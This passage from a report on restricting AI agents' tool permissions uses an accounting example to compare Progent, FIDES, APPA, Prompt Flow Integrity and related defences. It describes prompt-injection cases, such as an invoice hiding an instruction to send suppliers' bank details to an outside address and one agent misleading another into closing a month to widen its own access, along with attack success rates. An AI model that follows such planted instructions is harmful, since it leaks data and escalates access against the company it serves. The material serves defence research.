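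Oracle stresses that the two checks are independent, so a mistake in one need not become a breach. But both depend on knowing who the user is, and Oracle acknowledges that an error there weakens everything after it. The check against the request could also be hard to make reliable, because something must first turn words like "this month's sales report" into particular files and operations. If a model does that step, it may misread the request. Oracle leaves the details of the checks to later posts. It describes the prototype as a reference implementation, not a new cloud service, and gives an example but no test results.

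### Google Cloud's rule for read-only tools

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a rule that refuses any MCP tool not labelled read-only. A company can apply it to one project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation. The rule refuses a tool call when this condition is true:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The expression looks up the tool's read-only label. The `false` inside the brackets is the value to use if the tool has no label.

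| The tool's read-only label | Value used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Not refused |
| False | False | Refused |
| Missing | False | Refused |

Treating a missing label as false keeps a new tool blocked until somebody labels it. If the administrator set the fallback value to `true`, the rule would let every unlabelled tool through. AWS's context keys need the same care, because a missing value there can also change a rule's result.

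The rule also depends on correct labels, so it would let through a tool wrongly labelled read-only. It doesn't cover MCP servers from outside Google, so the company would need a different control for another supplier's accounting system.

Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains that the rule is one of several checks. The caller needs permission both to make MCP calls and to use the underlying resource. Someone who may call MCP tools but may not view a dataset's details can't get those details through a tool. The read-only condition applies only to MCP calls, so it would not stop an agent from changing the same data by running a command with its user's credentials.

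The rule can't distinguish closed periods from open ones, and neither can the simpler read/write scheme for Ana's and Ben's agents. The rule would also stop Ben's agent from drafting entries. Google Cloud can grant a named user access to a particular tool, so a company could treat Ana and Ben differently, but enforcing a limit of 5,000 on a draft requires checking the call's inputs.

### How Progent checks a call

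Progent is a research system that makes such checks. In the latest version of their paper, Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions on its inputs. Part of Ben's policy could look like this in simplified form:

```
allow   read_invoice  when  invoice_id in ["INV-2207", "INV-2208"]
allow   save_entry    when  amount <= 5000 and new_state == "draft"
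forbid  reconcile     when  true
```

Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern in text, and "and", "or" and "not" can combine them. When the agent calls a tool, Progent goes through these steps:

1. It selects the rules for that tool and puts the forbidding rules first.
2. It inserts the call's inputs into each rule's conditions until it finds a rule that applies.
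3. If that rule allows the call, the call goes ahead. If the rule forbids it, Progent blocks it.
4. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call.

Suppose Ben's agent tries to save an entry for 1,800 as posted. The amount is within the limit, but the new state isn't "draft", so the allowing rule doesn't apply and Progent blocks the call at step 4. An attempt to reconcile fails at step 3 because the condition `true` always holds.

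After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return a message. Shi and colleagues normally had it return a message explaining the refusal and encouraging the agent to try other tools or inputs. This helps the agent finish its legitimate work, but is safe only if Progent checks those other tools too. When Progent runs as a proxy in front of an existing product, it can't check built-in tools that bypass the MCP connection.

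A condition can use only the call's inputs. The number INV-2207 doesn't show whether the invoice's period is closed, so the policy above has to list the permitted invoices, and somebody would have to update the list every month. Ben's agent is also allowed to change only drafts it wrote itself, but Progent can't determine from the call who wrote an existing entry. The tool or the accounting system would have to check both the period and the author.

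### Which policy changes need approval

Progent normally uses a language model to write a policy for each task and to propose changes as the agent works. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email tells it to. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes letting the agent read email and post on Slack. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow posts only to that name.

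One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If it fools the model, the model may propose permission to send email. Progent therefore checks each proposal before applying it. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P*′ the proposed policy. Progent applies the change automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. A program called an SMT solver, which can determine whether any values satisfy a logical formula, tests this for all possible inputs. If Ben's limit falls from 5,000 to 1,000, the change takes effect automatically. If it rises to 10,000, a draft for 7,000 becomes possible, so the change needs approval. A change that lowers the limit but adds permission to send email also needs approval.

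Without approval, the agent's permissions can shrink but not grow, even if an attacker controls what the model proposes. In the AgentDojo experiments, only 6 per cent of changes needed approval. The guarantee depends on the approver, because a user who approves everything also approves the attacker's changes.

A company can add a fixed policy that Progent applies before the model's policy. Shi and colleagues claim that the combination never allows more than the fixed policy does, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. If the fixed policy neither allows nor forbids a call, the model's policy decides. With *G* as the fixed policy, *T* as the model's policy and *F*(*G*) as the calls that *G* forbids, the agent may make the calls in

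*A*(*G*) ∪ (*A*(*T*) \ *F*(*G*))

In Progent, the company's ceiling holds only for operations it explicitly forbids, so the combined policy is not an intersection. Like a deny list, the ceiling would not block a new operation added to the accounting system. A company using Progent for Ana's agent would need to forbid each new operation by name or change how the software combines the policies.

### Progent's results

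Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without Progent and 1.0 per cent with it.

Singh and Srinivasa report that when there was no attack, the agent's task completion fell slightly, from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent. Under attack, it rose from 54.0 to 61.3 per cent, probably because fewer attacks diverted the agent from its work.

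For these results, the researchers approved every proposed change automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about shrinking permissions therefore gave no protection, and the low rate mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the policies.

| How the policy could change | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| No changes after the model wrote the first policy | 2.5% |
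| Every change approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviewed the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy, which was in place before the model had read any untrusted material, provided most of the protection. The zero in the last row assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never let the agent send money to just anyone, and real users may be less careful.

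On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Policies written by hand reduced the rate to zero, but the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust. A company doesn't always know whether to trust a new tool.

The choice of model to write the policies made some difference, but attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5 per cent with every model tried. Progent also helped agents that already resisted attacks. It cut the attack success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore planted instructions.

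The researchers left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't prevent that, because booking a hotel is part of the task.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) also found that a model-written list of allowed tools provides much of the protection. Adding limits on tool inputs and call order reduced attack success by only a few more percentage points. The study applied its rules to recordings of AgentDojo runs, so it couldn't measure how a working agent would respond to a refusal.

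### Tests by other researchers

Testing with fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that another model rewrote after each round of results. PIGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, had stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time.

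Progent held up much better in that test. Narisetty and colleagues also tested it, using a small open model. The table compares these results with the original ones.

| Test | Agent's model | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, fixed attacks | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, fixed attacks | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| Ma and colleagues, rewritten attacks | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% |

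Narisetty and colleagues also wrote an attack aimed at Progent itself, which succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. They caution that they used a weak model and only one such attack. Their result is consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder to defeat than filters, but doesn't establish it.

Ma and colleagues found that vague requests were especially dangerous. Without any defence, fixed attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside material, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. When the user named the action, they succeeded 43.3 or 63.9 per cent of the time, depending on whether she also gave all the details. With Progent, the rate was at most 11 per cent for every kind of request. For many vague requests, the model had allowed only tools that read information. Ana's standing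 policy has a similar effect because it doesn't depend on how clearly she words her question.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that 24 of 629 attacks (3.8 per cent) succeeded against Progent in one run. That rate is low but higher than the original result, perhaps partly because the comparison used an adapted version of Progent.

These tests support checking calls outside the model. They give less direct evidence about per-user policies, because their rules are written for tasks and they don't compare two people with the same role but different limits.

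### The cost in delay and lost tasks

Stronger protection often means the agent finishes less work. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by up to 7 percentage points. DRIFT, which also restricts an agent's calls to a plan based on the user's request, reduced the share from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data from influencing the agent's plan, gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks with it, compared with 59 with Progent.

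Blocking legitimate actions is harder to justify when the model already resists the attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict allow list on AgentDojo's banking tasks. None of the 20 attacks succeeded against either of the two 2026 models tested, even without the gateway. The gateway reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100 to 80 per cent with both models, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The attacks were fixed, so the result doesn't show that the models would resist an attacker who adapts. A company could block fewer legitimate payments by having the gateway ask the user about a new recipient instead of refusing the payment.

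Delay comes mostly from models and people, since software can compare an amount with a limit very quickly. After each tool call, Progent calls a model to check whether the policy might need to change and, if so, calls it again to write the change. Shi and colleagues don't report how much time this adds. CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as much model input and 2.7 times as much output as an unprotected agent, according to figures collected by Narisetty and colleagues. When a change needs a person's approval, the agent may have to wait until that person is available.

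A standing policy avoids most of this delay, because the policy layer doesn't need to ask a model or Ana before refusing to reconcile the March account. It still has to send an extra request to the accounting system each time the agent reads an invoice, to check whether the invoice's period is closed.

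## Harm that narrower permissions do not prevent

A policy layer can check every call correctly and still let an agent do harm, because permitted operations can be harmful. Suppose the company lets Ana's agent read closed invoices and send messages so that it can pass figures to the auditors. A supplier hides an instruction in an invoice to send other suppliers' bank details to an outside address. The agent opens several closed invoices and sends the details in a message, and its policy allows both operations.

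### Reading an invoice, then sending a message

Checking each operation separately misses this harm because it depends on both the read and the send. Nothing has left the company when the agent reads, and by the time it sends, a policy layer such as Progent can inspect the message and the address but has no record of where the contents came from. The GitHub attack also combined reading and publishing, both of which the user was entitled to do.

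A list of permitted addresses would be a simple way to stop this message, though somebody would have to add each new auditor. It wouldn't stop an agent from sending payroll figures to a colleague on the list who isn't allowed to see them. Elastic least privilege's ban on certain combinations would also stop the message to the outside address. But it would keep Ana's agent from sending the auditors a figure after reading any invoice, because every invoice is private and contains a supplier's text.

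Information-flow control is more selective. It labels data when the agent obtains it, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before the data goes anywhere. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two labels, one for who may read the data and one for whether it comes from a trusted source. If the agent derives a result *z* from *x* and *y*, then

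readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

and *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* both are. A model's output may depend on anything it has read, so the system normally gives each new action the combined label of the whole conversation.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let an agent send data if no untrusted text has influenced the call, or if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The table applies their rule to Ana's agent, assuming that only the accountants and the finance director are allowed to read invoices.

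| What the agent tries to do | Has the model read untrusted text? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward an invoice to the auditor, as Ana asked, without reading it | No | Allow |
| Read the invoice with the hidden sentence | Yes, from now on | Allow |
| Send bank details to the outside address | Yes | Refuse, because the recipient may not read invoices |
| Send a total to Ben | Yes | Allow, because Ben may read invoices |

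The first row is possible in FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, because FIDES can store text from a tool in a variable, which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the text. In the last row, the hidden text could still make the agent send Ben a false total.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but such defences can leave work unfinished. Kolluri and colleagues report that they have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent when nobody could approve the blocked actions. Their system, PRUDENTIA, gives the model the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

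### Tests of Prompt Flow Integrity and APPA

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides the work between two agents. A trusted agent has the user's permissions but sees only a placeholder for each piece of outside text. An untrusted agent, with few permissions or none, reads the text. In Ana's case, the hidden sentence would reach only the untrusted agent, which has no tool for sending messages. If the trusted agent tries to use outside text in a sensitive operation, or to follow it as an instruction, the system asks the user first.

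APPA, a later system (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), also tracks trust and permitted readers. Each team tested its own system on two benchmarks.

| System and benchmark | Successful attacks without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Flow Integrity, AgentDojo | 39–81%, depending on the model | 0% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity, AgentBench OS | 95–100% | 0% |
| APPA, AgentThreatBench | 40–69%, with prompts that encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions | 0% |
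| APPA, Bench-Corp | 30–40% | 0% |

In the tests that produced the zeros for Prompt Flow Integrity, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the system warned the user, because the user might refuse. A user who approved everything would let some of those attacks through.

The system also made agents take 63 per cent longer on AgentDojo tasks and process 91 per cent more text. It doubled the share of tasks that agents completed without falling to an attack, from 28 to 56 per cent, but this still left 44 per cent unfinished. In just over half of the tasks that only the unprotected agent could complete, the protected agent failed because its model misused the placeholders. The tests used 2024 models, and newer ones may handle placeholders better.

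APPA lost much less work on Bench-Corp, a set of simulated office tasks. Agents completed 88 to 90 per cent of the tasks with APPA, compared with 90 to 92.5 per cent under permissive settings. When APPA blocks a call, it lists permitted ways to continue. It can also have the agent read an untrusted document in a temporary copy of the conversation, which returns only values in a fixed format, such as an invoice's total and due date. With one model, completion fell to 35 per cent without the listed options and to 56.5 per cent without the temporary copies. No attacks succeeded in either case, so these features mainly preserved useful work.

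One Bench-Corp tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single call. A system that updates the labels only after the call would detect the confidential data after it had been sent. So before running a call, APPA computes the label it would produce. This calculation depends on an accurate description of what each tool does.

Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because current leading models resist its standard attacks even without a defence. The AgentDojo results for FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity are therefore little evidence of how much protection either would add to a current model. APPA's tests used 2026 models but only 44 different task designs, repeated many times.

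### Answers that several people can read

An agent can disclose information without sending anything outside the company. Okta describes a finance chief who puts an agent in a shared Slack channel. A junior analyst asks about the quarterly compensation budget. The agent opens the salary files with the finance chief's permissions and answers in the channel, where everyone can read the chief executive's salary.

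Okta proposes finding out who will see the answer before the agent retrieves anything, and limiting the agent to records that all of them may read. Suppose the finance director's agent answers in a channel with her, Ana and a sales clerk. Let *R* be what the agent may read for the director. In the channel, it may read only

*R* ∩ *U*(Ana) ∩ *U*(clerk)

| Record | Director's agent | Ana | Sales clerk | Usable in the channel |
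|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department budgets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed invoices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payroll | Yes | No | No | No |

If the clerk asks how much the company spends on staff, the agent can give the budgeted figure but can't open the payroll. If the clerk weren't in the channel, the agent could also use closed invoices. In a private conversation with the director, it could use the budget, closed invoices and the payroll.

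The main drawback is that one person with few permissions limits the answers for everybody. In a company-wide channel, the agent could use only what every employee may read. The rule is also stricter than it needs to be for totals. The director might be happy to announce total salary costs, but the agent can't calculate them without opening records the clerk may not see. The director would have to give the figure herself or approve an exception.

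The list of recipients can also change after the agent answers. If a new member can read old messages, the company has to hide those messages or set the limit for the least privileged person who might join. Okta acknowledges that the calculation gives wrong answers if the permission records are out of date. It sells products for this work and reports no tests of the approach.

Okta also presents four security flaws from 2025 as examples of the same problem. In three of them, data could leave through a link or an outside address, so checking only the channel's members would not have stopped the leak. A system would also have to treat the outside server as a recipient, as information-flow control does.

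Colleagues and outsiders can also obtain private information through ordinary requests, without hidden instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent instructed to check identity and consent before sharing data. Under three new kinds of request, it disclosed 44 to 76 per cent of the protected items. The paper's system, FLOWSEAL, runs outside the conversation and checks every attempt to write or share data. With it, disclosure fell to between 0 and 3.3 per cent across all the tests, and the agent completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. A model still decides whether a proposed text reveals a protected record, but it doesn't see the conversation, which might mislead it.

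### Permissions that are dangerous together

Agents can also affect one another's access. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is necessary but not sufficient, because it is assessed separately for each identity. An agent that cannot open a record may be able to approve access for another agent, or write something that another agent reads and acts on. Parisel would therefore limit what an agent can reach through other agents as well as what it can do directly.

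In the accounting example, suppose the company adds a closing agent that may close a month once that month's work is complete, but can't read invoices. Ana's agent may read only closed invoices and may send messages to the closing agent. In October, a prompt injection leads Ana's agent to tell the closing agent that October is complete. The closing agent accepts this and closes the month, so Ana's agent can now read October's invoices.

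Each permission looks reasonable by itself, and Ana's agent never breaks its policy. The intersection rule doesn't help either, because the agent's permission to read closed invoices hasn't changed, but more invoices are now closed. Parisel calls this pattern decision manipulation, in which one agent influences another that controls its access.

To find such cases, Parisel draws a graph of the agents. An arrow from one agent to another requires two things. The first agent must be able to write to something the second reads, or the two must be able to communicate. Their permissions must also lie far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two operations *a* and *b* is

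*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* · 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with their sensitivity. The company adds an arrow if the largest distance between the two agents' operations reaches a threshold it has chosen. It then searches the graph for dangerous patterns, using its own list of which approvals open which records.

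In Parisel's worked example, the finance department is at depth 2 and the threshold is about 0.22. If invoices and accounting periods belong to different parts of that department and *F* is 1.75, the distance is

1.75 · 2^−5 ≈ 0.055

This is below the threshold, so the graph has no arrow between Ana's agent and the closing agent, and the search misses the problem. A threshold of 0.05 would catch it, but would also add arrows between many other agents in the department. With 60 accountants' agents, there are 3,540 ordered pairs. A computer can check them easily, but somebody has to decide which of the resulting arrows to permit.

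The distance also ignores the type of operation. The distance between reading an account and reconciling it is zero because both concern the same resource. Parisel acknowledges this, and also that the model leaves out time and changing workflows. He presents a theory and an invented example but does not test the theory on a company's permissions.

Its argument about influence is still useful without the formula. For each operation that opens or changes access, an administrator can ask which agents supply the information used to make the decision. Here, the closing agent should check the accounting system for unfinished work and ignore other agents' claims that there is none. The company could also leave closing to the finance director, though this would take some of her time.

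### Wrong suggestions that a person accepts

A person who makes the final decision can be misled too. Ben's agent isn't allowed to reconcile payments, but it can suggest which invoice a bank payment settles, because a suggestion is only text in its answer. Suppose a supplier has two unpaid invoices for 4,100 each and the agent picks the wrong one. If Ben follows the suggestion and clicks "reconcile", the ledger will be wrong and the log will record the action under his name, even though the policy worked as written.

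This can happen without a planted instruction. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from data injection, in which an attacker supplies false information that the agent treats as true. A supplier could put a misleading payment reference on an invoice. Limiting the agent's reply to an invoice number wouldn't prevent this, because the number can have the right format and still be wrong.

The evidence on whether Ben would notice is indirect. Kim and colleagues write that users may lack the expertise to judge a warning or may approve it blindly, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every blocked action in a successfully completed task. Neither this work nor the high approval rate for Claude Code shows how often an accountant accepts a wrong match.

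One proposed remedy is to interrupt people less, so they have more time for each decision. On AgentDojo, Prompt Flow Integrity raised 1.49 warnings per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every tool call. But it also warns the user whenever an answer contains untrusted text. Almost every match Ben's agent suggests would depend on a supplier's invoice, so he would get a warning with both good and bad suggestions. He could mark invoices as always trusted, but that would remove the protection along with the warnings.

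PRUDENTIA reduces interruptions by letting a user approve a source once instead of approving each action based on it. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, the user can endorse an email containing ten tasks, and the agent then carries out all ten without asking again. If she overlooks a bad instruction in the email, she will get no later prompt at which to catch it.

For reconciliation, the company could show Ben the bank payment and every open invoice for the same amount, taken directly from the accounting system, so he could see both candidates. Software could refuse a match if the amounts or suppliers differ, though that wouldn't catch this mistake. A second accountant could review large matches. All of this takes time, and if Ben has to repeat the agent's search, the suggestion has saved him very little time.

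The company can also test Ben's review by putting 20 wrong suggestions among 400 in a copy of the ledger and counting how many he accepts. If he accepts 12, his review is not much of a safeguard, regardless of who the policy allows to reconcile.

### Permissions withdrawn during a task

An agent can lose a permission between receiving a task and acting on it. Suppose Ben asks his agent at 4 p.m. to draft 30 entries overnight, and at 5 p.m. his manager removes drafting from the agent's policy. If the policy layer checked permissions only when Ben made the request, the agent would still write all 30 drafts.

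The layer has to repeat its checks immediately before each draft. It should look up:

- Ben's current permissions, the agent policy and the organisation's ceiling
- whether the entry's period is still open
- whether any approval the task depends on is still valid
- how much remains of any limit the agent shares with others.

Before the agent sends anything, the layer also has to check who may read the data now, because a label from Friday may name someone who has since left. These checks slow each step slightly, and the task may stop after 11 of Ben's 30 drafts.

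Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of withdrawing a permission depends on how far the operation has progressed. The table applies this to the accounting example.

| State of the work | What the company can still do | What withdrawing the permission does not do |
|---|---|---|
| The draft is waiting in the agent's queue | Refuse it at the next check | |
| Another service has accepted the request | Ask that service to cancel it, if it can | Cancel the request |
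| The request timed out | Block a retry and ask the service what happened | Show whether the first attempt succeeded |
| The agent has saved the draft | Delete it | Remove the draft |
| The agent has copied an invoice into its notes | Delete the copy or restrict its use | Remove the copy |
| The auditor has received a message | Ask the auditor to delete it | Recall the information |

Timeouts are particularly awkward because a retry may repeat an action that has already happened. The usual solution is to give each operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so the receiving system can detect a repeat. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. If it gets no confirmation of a draft for 4,000, for example, it might save two drafts for 2,000 each, which the accounting system would treat as new entries. If the first draft had gone through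 and Ben posted all three, he would record the cost twice.

Shared limits cause a similar problem. Suppose Ben's agent and a helper may together draft at most 5,000 for one supplier, and each checks the remaining amount before either has saved anything. Each could then draft 5,000. The system can prevent this by checking the amount and reserving it in a single step. But if the first request then times out, the company has to find out whether the draft exists before it can know whether to release the reservation. Until then, holding the reservation may block useful work, and releasing it may let the agents exceed the limit.

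APPA logs completed operations and can enforce a rule that forbids an agent from repeating one. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that an operation may succeed in the outside system without APPA receiving confirmation, in which case the log omits the operation and the rule may allow the agent to repeat it.

Copied data needs continued protection because an agent may use it long after the original task. *SPA* (2026) is a design for agents that keep results between requests. It stores the trust and confidentiality labels with those results, so text hidden in Monday's invoice remains untrusted when the agent uses its notes from that invoice on Thursday. If Ana loses access to invoices on Wednesday, her agent should no longer be able to use those notes. The system must therefore record which invoices each note came from and check Ana's current permissions each time the agent opens it.
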